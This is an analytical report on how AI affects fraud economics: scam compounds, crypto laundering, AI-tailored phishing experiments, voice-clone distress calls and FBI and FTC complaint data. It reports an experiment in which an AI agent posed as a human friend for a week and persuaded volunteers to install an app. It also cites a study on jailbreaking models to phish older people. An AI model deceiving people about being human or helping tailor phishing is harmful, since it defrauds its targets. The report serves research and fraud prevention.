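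In a week-long trial, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with a person and an AI agent, believing that both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI agent persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported more trust in the AI, and most of them sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. When it forgot someone's name, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteer accepted the apology.

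The gap in compliance was about six of the 22 volunteers. Some of it might be explained by the apps the partners recommended, since the human suggested a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so professional fraudsters would probably have done better. The volunteers had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, whereas most real targets never answer the first message. Nobody risked any money. The trial is therefore weak evidence that AI is better at this than an experienced fraudster, but it does show that a model from early 2025 could pass as a friend for a week, and models have improved a great deal since.

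Gressel and colleagues received no reports of gangs fully automating the trust-building stage. Insiders told them the main obstacle was that trafficked labour still cost less than AI access.

That may no longer be true. Suppose a conversation lasts 60 days and takes 40 replies a day, or 2,400 in all. If one worker handles 30 conversations at once, each conversation takes two days of work. If an AI wrote every reply for the price of answering one of Epoch's exam questions, the whole conversation would have cost $720 at the January 2025 price and 96 cents at the 2026 price, or $360 and 48 cents per day of work replaced.

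These figures are very rough. A gang could have used a weaker, cheaper model for small talk in 2025, and a model costs more to run when it has to process a long conversation before each reply than when it answers a single question. But even if the 2026 figure were ten times higher, it would be under $5 a day, which is probably less than a gang spends on food, housing and guards for a captive worker.

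### Whether scam compounds are replacing their workers

There is little sign that the scam compounds are emptying, as they should be if only cost mattered. UNICRI (2026), the United Nations' crime research institute, links at least 300,000 people to them. *Inside a huge compound on Thailand-Cambodia border where 10,000 workers scammed people* (Wu, 2026) describes a visit to a site of about 197 acres that Thailand's military had opened to journalists. INTERPOL counted trafficking victims of 66 nationalities in scam centres in early 2025 and nearly 80 by the end of the year. VOD's *Scam Networks Turn to Young Cambodians as Crackdown Intensifies* reports that gangs in the Cambodian city of Sihanoukville are recruiting local young people to replace foreign workers.

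This evidence doesn't rule out AI slowly replacing workers. It consists of headcounts and signs of hiring, and nobody has published figures over time that compare the number of workers with the number of conversations they hold. Ling Li, who studies the compounds, told Fortune (2025) that in some compounds AI already writes and sends the opening messages, and that it may eventually take over later steps. She is also one of Gressel's co-authors, so the two sources are not independent.

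Gangs have reasons to keep captive workers even when software is cheaper. One is that the captives themselves bring in money. Burns Koven describes a ransom that a trafficking victim paid into a cryptocurrency wallet that also held scam proceeds, and workers told Gressel and colleagues about inflated charges that kept them in debt. Another is that AI companies close accounts they catch being misused. OpenAI banned a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely came from Cambodia, probably from around Poipet, a city that reporters have often linked to scam compounds. Such bans confirm that offenders use mainstream AI products, but a company can see only its own accounts and seldom learns who lost money.

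Police pressure gives scam centres a reason to replace workers with AI, since officers can raid a building full of workers more easily than they can find a program. INTERPOL officials say in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) that inexpensive AI tools are one reason the centres keep running despite the crackdown.

Whether AI assists a gang's workers or replaces them makes a large difference to victims. Some gangs are testing a system that lets one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. If that tripled the number of conversations per worker, labour per conversation would fall by two-thirds, and a gang might keep talking to a few people it would once have dropped as too poor. Replacing workers entirely could cut the cost of a conversation a hundredfold or more, leaving gangs little reason to drop anyone who kept replying.

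Even then, somebody has to take the money, and insiders said that gangs give this stage to senior staff because a mistake can waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep doing it. If software delivered ten times as many trusting victims to the same few specialists, the specialists would have good reason to start with the richest. More people of modest means would then be drawn into a false friendship, but they would not necessarily lose their savings, at least until gangs automated the last stage or trained more people to do it.

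### Getting the money out

Florêncio and Herley found that a shortage of money mules limited password theft. Cryptocurrency lets fraudsters get around this shortage. The victim buys the currency and sends it, the payment crosses borders almost at once, and no bank can reverse it. People who have never owned cryptocurrency can pay cash into a cryptocurrency ATM, and Burns Koven says fraudsters often direct older victims to these machines. Frauds that end in a bank transfer still need somebody's account to receive the money.

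A simpler method is to have the victim buy a gift card and read out the code. An offender who sells the code usually gets less than the card's face value. Because the offender loses a percentage of the amount and not a fixed fee, gift cards suit frauds that take a few hundred dollars from each person.

Large sums in cryptocurrency need laundering before anyone can spend them openly. Chinese-language laundering networks have become a main channel for this. A Senate Banking Committee advisory quotes two analytics companies' estimates of the networks' business, one of over $16 billion for 2025 and the other of over $100 billion. Burns Koven doesn't report any fees, so it is hard to say what k now is for a romance-baiting gang.

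Fraudsters also risk losing everything they steal. Cryptocurrency payments leave a public record, and police can sometimes seize the money years later. In November 2025, British police secured convictions over an investment fraud with more than 128,000 victims, from which they had recovered over 61,000 bitcoin, worth around £5 billion. But laundering networks recover quickly from enforcement. When US authorities cut off one large marketplace for laundering services, most of its vendors carried on elsewhere.

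Cryptocurrency has probably done more than AI to make large investment frauds profitable. According to Burns Koven, scammers received over $12 billion in cryptocurrency in each of the past five years, and she expects the 2025 total to pass $17 billion. Language models became the compounds' main writing tool only in 2024, so the business was already very large when workers typed every message, and it has grown by at most 40% or so since. Coerced labour also helped by keeping the cost of conversation low before software could.

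These totals are imperfect evidence because they move with the price of cryptocurrency and leave out frauds paid for in any other way. AI has probably made more difference to impersonation frauds paid by gift card or bank transfer. Fraudsters could collect money in those ways long before language models, but a convincing voice or message was harder to produce.

### The claim that AI makes fraud 4.5 times more profitable

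INTERPOL (2026) stated in a press release of 16 March 2026 that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Goldstein and Moschetta's World Economic Forum article, *How AI Is fuelling global cyber fraud*, repeated the figure but compared AI-enhanced fraud with "traditional cybercrime methods", which would include hacking and ransomware. In its full assessment, INTERPOL called the number an estimate and cited only a January 2026 article by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments and sells fraud-detection software.

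Burns Koven, who heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, presented the data to the Senate committee the day after that article appeared. Her company had looked for scams that visibly paid Chinese sellers of AI tools, such as face-swapping software, in cryptocurrency. These scams took in an average of $3.2 million per operation, about 4.5 times the $719,000 average for scams with no such visible payment. The 4.5 figure therefore compares revenue before costs and does not directly measure profit.

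It also doesn't show that AI caused the difference. Using the same method, Chainalysis found that scams using phishing kits were 688 times as effective in dollar terms as regular scams, and that those buying social media accounts in bulk were 238 times as effective. A phishing kit can't plausibly multiply a fraudster's income by 688. Large, well-organized gangs buy every kind of tool while small-time fraudsters buy few, so any purchase will look hugely profitable. The comparison also understates AI's effect in one way, because some scammers in the comparison group must have used AI that they got free or paid for by card.

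In the same data, scams that paid AI sellers had a median revenue of $4,838 a day and averaged 35.1 incoming transfers a day, compared with $518 and 3.89 for other scams. That is roughly $138 per transfer for the first group and $133 for the second, though the calculation is crude because it divides a median by an average. If it is even roughly right, the scams that paid AI sellers earned more by collecting many more payments of about the usual size. This may mean they had more victims, although one victim may make several transfers.

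## Phishing messages tailored to ordinary people

Most phishing messages try to get the recipient to open a link and then give away a password, install something or pay. Offenders send the same text in bulk, but they have also long practised spear phishing, in which they research one person and write something that person is likely to believe. Researchers can measure how well tailoring works more directly in phishing than in other frauds, by sending people harmless imitations and counting the clicks.

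Offenders mostly kept spear phishing for valuable targets, as Herley's arithmetic predicts. One such target was John Podesta, who chaired Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. If software can research a target and write the email for a few cents, people with ordinary jobs and bank balances might also receive emails written for them alone. Whether offenders would bother depends on how much better such emails work than bulk ones.

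### The first test with automated research

For *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people, mainly through university flyers and mailing lists. The volunteers stated their affiliation and field and agreed to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers did not tell them that the emails would imitate phishing or that their clicks would be recorded.

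The researchers split the participants at random into four groups of about 25. One group received ordinary spam, toned down until email programs let it through, and 12% clicked. Another received an email that human experts had written to appeal to students and researchers in general, and 54% clicked. For the third group, software searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it, and 54% clicked. For the last group, a person checked and sometimes corrected the software's work, and 56% clicked. The profiles were accurate and useful for 88% of people, and 4% of the profiles described somebody else.

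Each fully automated email cost about four cents. The researchers spent 34 minutes per person when they did the same work by hand for four people.

In groups this small, the percentages amount to three clicks on the spam and 13 or 14 on each of the other emails. These counts are enough to show that the AI emails drew more clicks than ordinary spam, but not that AI writes as well as an expert. The comparison with experts was also uneven, because the software tailored each email to one person while the experts wrote a single email for their whole group.

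Heiding and colleagues also estimated profits. They assumed a successful fraud brings in $136, an industry figure. They found no credible data on how many clicks lead to money, so they borrowed conversion rates from legitimate online marketing, which ranged from 0.6% to 7.9% with a median of 2.35%. At the median rate, and with the offender's time valued at a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, automated phishing earned about $95 an hour, while expert phishing lost $2 an hour.

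Their numbers can also go into the break-even formula. An expert's half-hour costs about $2.75 per target, while the automated email costs about 14 cents, including one minute of a person's time. Roughly 1.3% of targets end up paying in both cases, so the break-even value before cash-out falls from about $215 to about $11. If these assumptions held, almost anyone with a bank account would be worth targeting.

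However, Heiding and colleagues warn that the estimate is probably too high because it leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money. That omission matters a lot because a click is worth only $3.20 on average (2.35% of $136), enough to pay for about 35 minutes of work at the Russian wage. If cash-out cost $100 per victim, only 85 cents per click would be left for everything else.

### A test on 7,741 employees

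Czybik and colleagues ran a much larger experiment at a German university, as part of its regular security training. They searched the web for the email addresses of all 7,741 employees and found public information linked to 4,010 of them, or 52%. Software used this information to write individual emails to 3,310 people. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. Everyone else received a generic email, either a fake password notice adapted from earlier training or an AI-written invitation to a staff survey.

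Czybik and colleagues sent AI-tailored emails to employees who had public information about them, and 10.0% clicked. Among about 600 employees who also had public information but received generic emails, around 6% clicked, so tailoring somewhat less than doubled the click rate. That is a much smaller gain than the factor of 4.5 in the older experiment Herley cited. Czybik and colleagues conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate because they compare the 10.0% with a rate of about 4% for each generic email. However, most of the generic emails went to employees with no public information, who may have been less active on email or had less reason to open a message from outside.

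Tailoring phishing emails can be profitable even if it produces only a few more clicks. The whole process cost about $120 for 4,010 emails, or three cents each. If tailoring produces four extra clicks per hundred emails, each extra click costs about 75 cents. At Heiding and colleagues' median conversion rate, each additional person who pays costs the offender around $32. An offender who takes a few hundred dollars from each victim could easily afford that.

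The lower click rate makes the 2024 profit estimate look optimistic. Heiding and colleagues estimated that their software cost about $16,000 to build, which an offender would recover after contacting about 10,000 people. At a 10% click rate, with everything else unchanged, the offender would have to contact about 90,000. That is still a small number for someone working online, and the software has probably become cheaper to build.

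Neither click rate is a good estimate of how often people would click in a normal inbox. The German university had told its staff to expect a phishing exercise and to delete anything suspicious, and the researchers made sure that its spam filter let everything through. The 2024 volunteers had agreed to receive emails about their interests.

The hand-written emails did best, with 24 clicks from the 99 that arrived. Software had matched the experts in the 2024 study, but two differences between the studies could explain this. The German researchers used small language models that ran on a single graphics card, partly to protect their colleagues' privacy, and found in a brief trial that a commercial model produced better profiles. Their human writer also tailored every email individually, which the 2024 experts had not done. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those either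 team used, so the gap between software and human writers has probably narrowed.

The click rate on tailored emails also depended on how much there was to find about the recipient. It was above 12% among people with short or medium-length profiles but only about 6% among those with the longest, who clicked on generic emails almost as often. In this experiment, tailoring therefore increased the risk most for people with little more than a staff page, and barely at all for the most visible people. Czybik and colleagues found that the software paraphrased more and used fewer specific facts when it had a lot of material. Prominent academics may also be more used to unsolicited invitations. Better models should fix the first problem but might not fix the second.

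### How much personal detail helps

Universities and public bodies often have to publish their employees' names and duties. Many other people publish far more about themselves on social media. Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026), in *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, collected posts from 200 randomly chosen public Instagram accounts and had five language models write nearly 18,000 phishing emails to the account holders, none of which were sent. They estimate that each email cost $0.002 to $0.004 to generate, although the prices and text lengths they give for one of the more expensive models imply a cost of just over a cent. About ten posts supplied most of the usable information about a person.

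Seventy Americans then rated a sample of emails on a five-point scale of suspicion. Real phishing emails scored 4.44 and the AI-written ones 2.75. The AI emails even seemed less suspicious than genuine office emails, which scored 3.11.

However, the raters did not know the people in the emails and could not tell whether the details were true. Most were false, because a typical email contained only one or two facts from the person's posts and the model had invented the other names and places. A recipient asked about a holiday they never took would probably notice.

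In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States to judge simulated phishing emails about their own jobs. Participants supplied their job title, their responsibilities, a colleague's first name and a project they shared with that colleague. A language model wrote eight emails for each person, using more of this information in some than in others. Participants knew that all the emails were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete it or report it.

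People said they would open the link 31.9% of the time when the email mentioned only their workplace, and 43.0% of the time when it also included their name, job title, duties, a colleague and a shared project. Adding just the name, job title and duties made no clear difference. Only emails written with the colleague and shared project did clearly better, and a web search often would not turn up those details. Wrong details could make people suspicious, as happened with one participant whose email mentioned lesson plans that were not part of the job.

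The four sets of results are hard to compare because the researchers measured different things, as the table shows. None of them measured losses.

| Source | Participants | Measure | Result | AI cost per email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | 101 university volunteers | Clicks | 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for AI-tailored emails | About 4 cents |
| Czybik and colleagues | 7,741 university employees | Clicks | About 4% for generic emails, 10% for AI-tailored ones | About 3 cents |
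| Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | 70 paid raters | Suspicion, from 1 to 5 | 4.44 for real phishing, 2.75 for AI-written emails | 0.2 to 0.4 cents |
| Francia and colleagues | 180 US workers | Stated intention to click | 31.9% with the workplace only, 43.0% with the most detail | Not reported |

### Who receives tailored messages and who responds

Although offenders could tailor phishing emails cheaply, most do not yet seem to have been doing so much. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues compared the emails that models wrote for their study with 3,937 real ones from an industry database, all from September 2023 or later, which AI raters had classed as spear phishing. Only 8.6% of the real emails contained personal details such as a name, an interest or a recent activity, compared with 75% to 92% of the models' emails. "Spear phishing" is therefore a loose label for most of the real emails, since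 the term usually implies a personalized message.

The database may miss the most personalised messages, though. Among people in Francia and colleagues' survey who would not open the link, the share who chose to report the email fell from 37% to 28% when it contained more personal detail, while more chose to just delete it. If people behave this way with real emails, tailored phishing will be underrepresented in any collection of reported messages. Francia and colleagues also caution that the available complaint and incident statistics cannot show whether phishing is becoming more targeted, because each source counts something different.

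The evidence on age is thin. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, of whom 12 (11%) clicked. The clicks amounted to 4.5% of the emails, about the rate at which the German university's staff clicked on generic ones. With so few clicks, the true share of such volunteers who would click could be anywhere from about 6% to 18%. The study had no younger comparison group, so it does not show that older people are easier to deceive.

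Francia and colleagues found no statistically significant effects of age, gender, earlier experience of phishing or confidence in spotting it. Their participants were 37 on average and the oldest was 69, so the study provides little evidence about people in their seventies and eighties.

Evidence about jobs is no better. In training exercises at the German university in 2024, 5.3% of scientific staff and 7.0% of other staff clicked on fake emails, but the two groups received different emails, which alone might explain the gap. Czybik and colleagues also describe a test on nearly 37,000 employees of several organizations in which click rates passed 30%, particularly at smaller companies. This fits Murphy and Stone's argument that many businesses have neglected security because nobody bothered to attack them.

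Occupation probably affects who receives a tailored email more than who believes it. Scammers can easily tailor an email to a teacher or council employee with a page on an official website, or to anyone with a public social media account. People without such public information would mostly keep receiving bulk phishing, unless their details leak in some other way.

### Complaints from people over 60

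Judging by US complaint figures, phishing appears at first sight to have shifted sharply towards older people. The FBI counted 2,856 complaints of phishing and spoofing (faking a sender's identity) from people aged 60 and over in 2023, 23,252 in 2024 and 48,064 in 2025, a seventeenfold rise in two years. Language models became much better and cheaper over the same period.

The picture changes when these numbers stand next to the totals for all ages in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

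| Phishing and spoofing | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints, all ages | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Complaints from people aged 60 and over | 2,856 | 23,252 | 48,064 |
| Share from people aged 60 and over | 1% | 12% | 25% |
| Reported losses, all ages | $18.7 million | $70.0 million | $215.8 million |
| Average loss per complaint | $63 | $362 | $1,127 |

The seventeenfold rise in phishing complaints from older people between 2023 and 2025 is no evidence of a rise in attacks, because the 2023 figure is implausible. Total phishing complaints fell by more than a third over the same period. People over 60 filed about 20% of all complaints to the FBI in 2025, across all types of crime, and it is hard to believe that they filed only 1% of the phishing complaints two years earlier. More likely, most phishing complaints in 2023 did not record the person's age, or the FBI sorted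 older people's complaints under other headings. If older people had filed 20% of the phishing complaints in 2023, they would have filed about 60,000, which is more than they filed in 2025.

The doubling between 2024 and 2025 is harder to dismiss, because the total hardly changed. Complaints of every kind from people over 60 rose by a little more than a third that year, from the roughly 147,000 that Heiding and Lermen cite to 201,266, so some real growth in phishing against older people is plausible. But if a change in recording caused most of the jump in 2024, it may also have affected the 2025 figures, and the totals alone are not enough to separate real growth from the effects of that change.

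Phishing does not appear to single out older people in the 2025 figures. People in their thirties, forties and fifties each filed around 27,000 complaints, and those in their twenties about 20,000. The United States has a little under twice as many people over 60 as in their thirties, so the rate of complaints per person is about the same in both groups. Average losses were between $1,150 and $1,200 per complaint for people in their thirties, forties and fifties, and about $400 for people in their twenties. The figures cover only complaints, and age may affect whether people report an attack as well as whether they receive one.

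The FBI also marks complaints in which the victim's report refers to AI. In 2025, 803 phishing complaints, or 0.4%, referred to AI. Their average loss was about $12,800, more than eleven times the average for all phishing complaints. People usually can't tell whether AI wrote a fluent email, so 803 is almost certainly a large undercount. The average loss may be high because people look harder for an explanation, or investigators ask more questions, after a large loss.

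### How the predictions fare

The experiments partly support the prediction that more victims will be people with neither wealth nor fame. An offender can now find and write to a university secretary for about three cents, and enough such people click to make the messages useful to the offender. There is no good evidence yet that these people are becoming victims in larger numbers. Real phishing messages contained few personal details in the only sample where anyone has counted them, and the complaint figures do not separate tailored messages from bulk ones.

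The prediction was that the typical loss would fall as total losses rose. Reported phishing losses rose more than elevenfold between 2023 and 2025, but the average loss rose even faster. At face value, this is the opposite of the prediction and more consistent with offenders moving to richer targets. But an average can also rise because of a few very large losses, or because fewer people file complaints about emails that cost them nothing. The median loss among people who lost money would be a proper test, but the published totals do not include it.

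The phishing category also leaves out much of the damage phishing does. The FBI attributes $359.7 million of losses in 2025 to criminals who took over accounts by posing as a bank's support staff. That is more than the total recorded loss from phishing and spoofing, so much of it must be recorded under other crimes. Frauds that begin with a tailored email and end in an emptied account may be growing without showing up in the phishing figures.

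The prediction about susceptible people applies only where each attempt still takes effort, and a three-cent email takes almost none. If offenders do select their victims, they should therefore do so later, when one of them has to take over the conversation or carry out the theft. None of the experiments followed recipients to that stage or compared earlier fraud victims with other people, so they did not test whether offenders return to the same people.

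The remaining prediction is that the cost of cashing out will stop attacks from spreading to people with less to lose. The only evidence is Heiding and colleagues' profit model, which is consistent with it. When they assumed that 7.9% of clicks led to money, an offender had to contact 2,859 people to recover the cost of the software. When they assumed 0.6%, the number rose almost twentyfold, to 54,123. Emails already cost so little that making them free would hardly change either number.

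## Cloned voices and calls that imitate relatives

A call in a cloned voice involves two people besides the offender, whereas a phishing email needs only one. The offender must have a recording of the person imitated, and the person who pays must know that voice and care about the person it belongs to. In a typical family emergency call, the caller pretends to be a grandson who is in jail or has crashed a car and needs money at once. The real grandson loses nothing and may never find out that somebody copied his voice.

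### Why both people have to be suitable

In routine activity theory, value, visibility and access are properties of one target, but in a call that imitates a relative they are split between two people. The person imitated has to be visible enough for the offender to get a recording, but need not have any money. The person who pays needs money and a phone number that the offender can find, but may never have posted anything online. Many teenagers who post videos have no savings of their own but have grandparents who do, and many of those grandparents post nothing. The offender has to find both people and know that they are related.

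When a caller pretends to be someone's grandson, the real grandson is the person best able to stop the fraud, because one call to him ends it. Offenders try to prevent that call. The FTC (2018), the US consumer protection agency, found that callers often told people to keep the matter secret. In about half of the reports of cash payments, the caller claimed to be in jail or other legal trouble, which would also explain why the grandson could not answer his phone.

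Public figures are easier to exploit, since recordings of them are everywhere and almost everyone recognizes their voices. In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The magician and hypnotist who made the recording earned $150 for it, or at most about a cent and a half per recipient. In Herley's terms, this is a scalable attack. Imitating a grandson is not scalable, however cheap the cloning software becomes, because a private person's voice convinces only a few friends and relatives, and the offender has to find a new recording and a new family for almost every payment.

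Fewer people know an executive's voice, but some of those who do can move millions of dollars. Executives also speak at conferences and in promotional videos, which gives fraudsters recordings to clone. The best-known case came to light in Hong Kong in early 2024. An employee of the British engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction and suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to the Hong Kong police, everyone else on the call was fake. The employee then made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, or about US$25 million.

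Losses on that scale are exceptional, but companies lose far more per case than households. In business email compromise, a fraudster poses as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. The FBI received 135 such complaints in 2025 that referred to AI, with an average loss of about $224,000. Some involved only written messages. An offender who expects to take that much can justify spending days researching one company.

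When cloning a voice took a lot of recorded speech, executives and politicians were also the only people with enough of it. The head of a company that sells protection against voice fraud told AARP, the American association for older people, that a clone took 20 hours of recordings eight years ago and takes three seconds now. His company benefits from alarming numbers, but academic researchers have also made convincing clones from short recordings.

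### Whether listeners can recognize a clone

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. They cloned the voices of 220 Americans from two short recordings of each person, using a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month.

In one test, 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The researchers did not mention AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners judged them to be the same person about 80% of the time. The typical listener made that judgment for only 11% of pairs from different people with similar voices, so listeners were not simply agreeing to everything.

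Another 300 people heard single clips and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They recognized 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, when guessing would have given 50%. Barrington and colleagues cite three earlier studies that used less advanced cloning, in which accuracy ranged from 70% to 80%.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners did even worse. They made clones from about four minutes of speech per person and removed breaths and noise from both the real and the artificial recordings. In one experiment, 50 British listeners classed 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices as human. In another, listeners classed 70% of the clones and 72% of the real voices as human, but only about 40% of artificial voices that weren't copied from anyone.

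All these listeners were judging strangers' voices, whereas a mother has heard her son speak for decades. Lavan and colleagues mention related work in which people who knew a speaker rated a clone favourably only to the extent that it sounded like that person. Familiarity should therefore make a poor clone less convincing. But the listeners sat calmly at a computer and heard clear audio, and many knew that some voices were artificial. A mother who hears crying on a bad phone line has none of these advantages. None of the experiments tested frightened relatives, so the error rates are evidence that clones are good imitations, but they don't measure how often an emergency call would succeed.

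The evidence on age is mixed. Barrington and colleagues found no significant effect of the listener's age, but their listeners averaged 35, and few can have been as old as a typical grandparent. Lavan and colleagues recruited nobody over 65. AARP describes a 2025 British study in which people recognized AI-generated images and voices only 51% of the time and older adults did worse, but AARP doesn't say how much worse.

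Teaching people to listen more carefully may not help much. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that a brief course of training changed how listeners' brains responded to artificial speech, but that the listeners became no better at telling it from real speech. Calling the relative back works however good the clone is.

### A small share of reported losses

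The FBI uses the term "distress" scams for calls that imitate a loved one in trouble. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to them in 2025, about one dollar in every 4,000 of the $20.9 billion in all reported losses. Arup alone lost about five times as much in 2024. The FBI gives the $5 million figure in a chapter on AI and describes voice cloning as part of the method, but does not make clear whether every case involved an artificial voice.

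These calls are far more prominent in the press. AARP lists "family in distress" calls first when it explains what AI-related fraud includes. The first victim in The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026) is a Californian woman who lost more than $5,000 to an imitation of her daughter's voice. Scientific American's *Why Scammers Target Seniors* begins with a man who believed his son had hit a pregnant woman with a car. A second caller, posing as the son's lawyer, demanded $9,200 for bail, and the man lost $25,000 in all.

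Such losses are serious for a household but harder to document than Arup's. A company has bank records, colleagues who can contradict the story, and usually a police investigation. Few families have a recording of the call, so it is usually impossible to check whether the voice was a clone, an actor or a stranger on a bad line.

Victims who never complain could explain part of the gap. The FTC (2025) describes a study that compared the customer records of fraudulent companies with complaints to the FTC and its partners. Only 2.0% of victims had complained in cases where the average loss was below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases where the average was higher. If the same rates applied to distress calls, the real losses in 2025 would be between $75 million and $250 million.

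However, victims of other frauds seldom complain either. Distress calls would make up a larger share of all fraud than of reported fraud only if their victims were less likely to complain than other victims, and there is reason to doubt that they are. Someone who has paid a false grandson's bail usually learns the truth as soon as they speak to the real one, whereas a victim of investment fraud may believe in the investment for months. Shame might discourage victims of distress calls from complaining, but it affects victims of romance fraud as well.

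The FBI warns that victims may also fail to recognize AI. They can just as easily mistake a human caller for AI. In Generations, a magazine on ageing, a woman attributes a call she received about seven years earlier to voice-cloning AI, though an ordinary fraudster at that time would more likely have used an actor.

Suppose that one distress call in ten used a cloned voice, and that victims judged voices as well as the listeners in Barrington and colleagues' experiment did. They would blame AI for 61% of the cloned calls and 33% of the others. That is 35% of all calls, and more than four-fifths of the calls they blamed on AI would not have used a clone. Real victims have more to go on than a short clip, but a complaint that mentions a cloned voice is still weak evidence that one was used.

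Failure to recognize AI can't fully explain the gap, because family emergency calls are a small category even in data that covers them whether or not AI was used. The FBI's *2023 Elder Fraud Report* counts a little over 200 complaints about "grandparent scams" from people over 60, with losses of about $2.3 million. Among 2024 reports from older people who lost money to phone calls, the FTC found that 40% involved callers posing as businesses, 23% involved callers posing as the government, and 15% involved prizes or lotteries. Calls imitating relatives fall within the remaining 22%, along with all other types.

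### What fraudsters did without cloning

Fraudsters were passing for people's grandchildren before they could clone voices. According to the FTC's 2018 analysis, callers explained an unfamiliar voice by sobbing or claiming to have a broken nose. They took personal details from social media, or waited for the target to ask something like "Steve, is that you?" and then used that name. People aged 70 and over who sent cash to a supposed relative or friend lost a median of $9,000.

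Whole call centres can use the same method. CBS News reported that US prosecutors charged 16 people in 2024 over an operation in the Dominican Republic whose callers allegedly posed as the grandchildren of hundreds of Americans. The allegation involves human callers and includes no mention of cloned voices.

A fraudster who relies on acting can call anyone who sounds old enough to have grandchildren, but one who uses a cloned voice must first find a recording of a grandson and identify his grandparents. If a caller's time costs $5.47 an hour, the Russian wage that Heiding and colleagues used, and a cold call takes two minutes, each attempt costs about 18 cents. If the fraudster spends half an hour on research first, the cost rises to $2.92, and the cloned call must succeed 16 times as often to achieve the same cost per victim.

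If software could do the research for four cents, as it did for Heiding and colleagues' emails, the cloned call would need to succeed only about 1.2 times as often. These numbers are hypothetical, but they suggest that finding the right relative is a bigger obstacle than copying the voice. Cloned calls could become much more common once AI agents can reliably and cheaply connect a teenager's videos to a grandmother's phone number.

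### Emergency calls before and after cheap cloning

If cloning had transformed this fraud, losses should have risen sharply after about 2023, when services that could copy a voice from a short recording became widely available. No agency has published a continuous series, so the table combines the FTC's totals for people posing as relatives or friends, the FBI's figures, and a 2021 FBI count reported by McKnight's Senior Living, a trade publication.

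| Period | What the agency counted | Reports | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to October 2017 | FTC: relatives and friends, all ages | Not given | $26 million |
| Year to October 2018 | FTC: relatives and friends, all ages | Not given | $41 million |
| 2021 | FBI: grandparent scams, older adults | Over 450 | About $6.5 million |
| 2023 | FBI: grandparent scams, people over 60 | Over 200 | About $2.3 million |
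| 2025 | FBI: distress scams | Not given | Over $5 million |

The FTC's figures are much larger because its database combines complaints from dozens of organizations and its category is wider. They can't be compared with the FBI's to show that losses fell, but they do show that losses grew by more than half in a year without cheap voice cloning contributing.

The FBI's loss figures fell by nearly two-thirds between 2021 and 2023 and then seem to have more than doubled. With only a few hundred complaints a year, a handful of large losses could account for much of either change. The 2025 figure may also cover more ages or fewer kinds of call than the earlier ones. According to the FBI's *2021 IC3 Elder Fraud Annual Report* (2022), people over 60 lost $1.7 billion to all the crimes they reported that year. Grandparent scams made up about 0.4% of older people's losses in 2021 and less than 0.1%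 in 2023. Even if people over 60 suffered all the distress losses in 2025, the share would still be below 0.1%.

*Top Scams of 2025* (2026), from the consumer website Fraud.org, also shows no surge in a different set of complaints. Family and friend imposters account for 1.6% of them, slightly less than in 2024, with a median loss of $434. The FTC's median in 2018 was about $2,000. The lower median is not good evidence that cloned calls now take smaller sums, because the two samples are different and a category like this also includes text messages from supposed relatives, which need no voice.

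Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to imposters of all kinds in 2025, according to the FTC (2026). Its announcement gave separate totals for people posing as businesses (nearly $1 billion) and as government officials (about $920 million), but not for people posing as relatives, the total that would be most useful here.

Companies that sell security products have published much higher figures. In a 2023 McAfee survey of about 7,000 people in seven countries, one in ten said they had personally experienced an AI voice scam, and 77% of those said they had lost money. If the same rates held for the roughly 260 million adults in the United States, about 20 million of them would have lost money to a cloned voice within months of cheap cloning becoming widespread. Respondents could not know whether a voice was artificial, and a company that sells protection has little reason to question a high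 figure.

A newspaper column from CNHI (2026) states that three seconds of audio can reproduce a loved one's voice with "85% accuracy", but the figure has no clear meaning because the column does not explain what would count as 100%. Barrington and colleagues' 80% is more informative because it measures how often listeners accepted the clone.

### Why older people pay

*Cyber-enabled imposter scams against older adults in the United States* (Shapiro, 2025) analyses three imposter scams using a version of routine activity theory that also considers people's lifestyles. Shapiro examines how offenders manipulate and persuade, and explains how AI could increase older people's exposure and susceptibility to scams. She argues that mental shortcuts and declining cognitive, physical and social abilities interfere with victims' ability to make rational decisions. She treats government agencies and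 laws as the guardians against these scams, and recommends teaching older people to recognize scams and evaluate risks.

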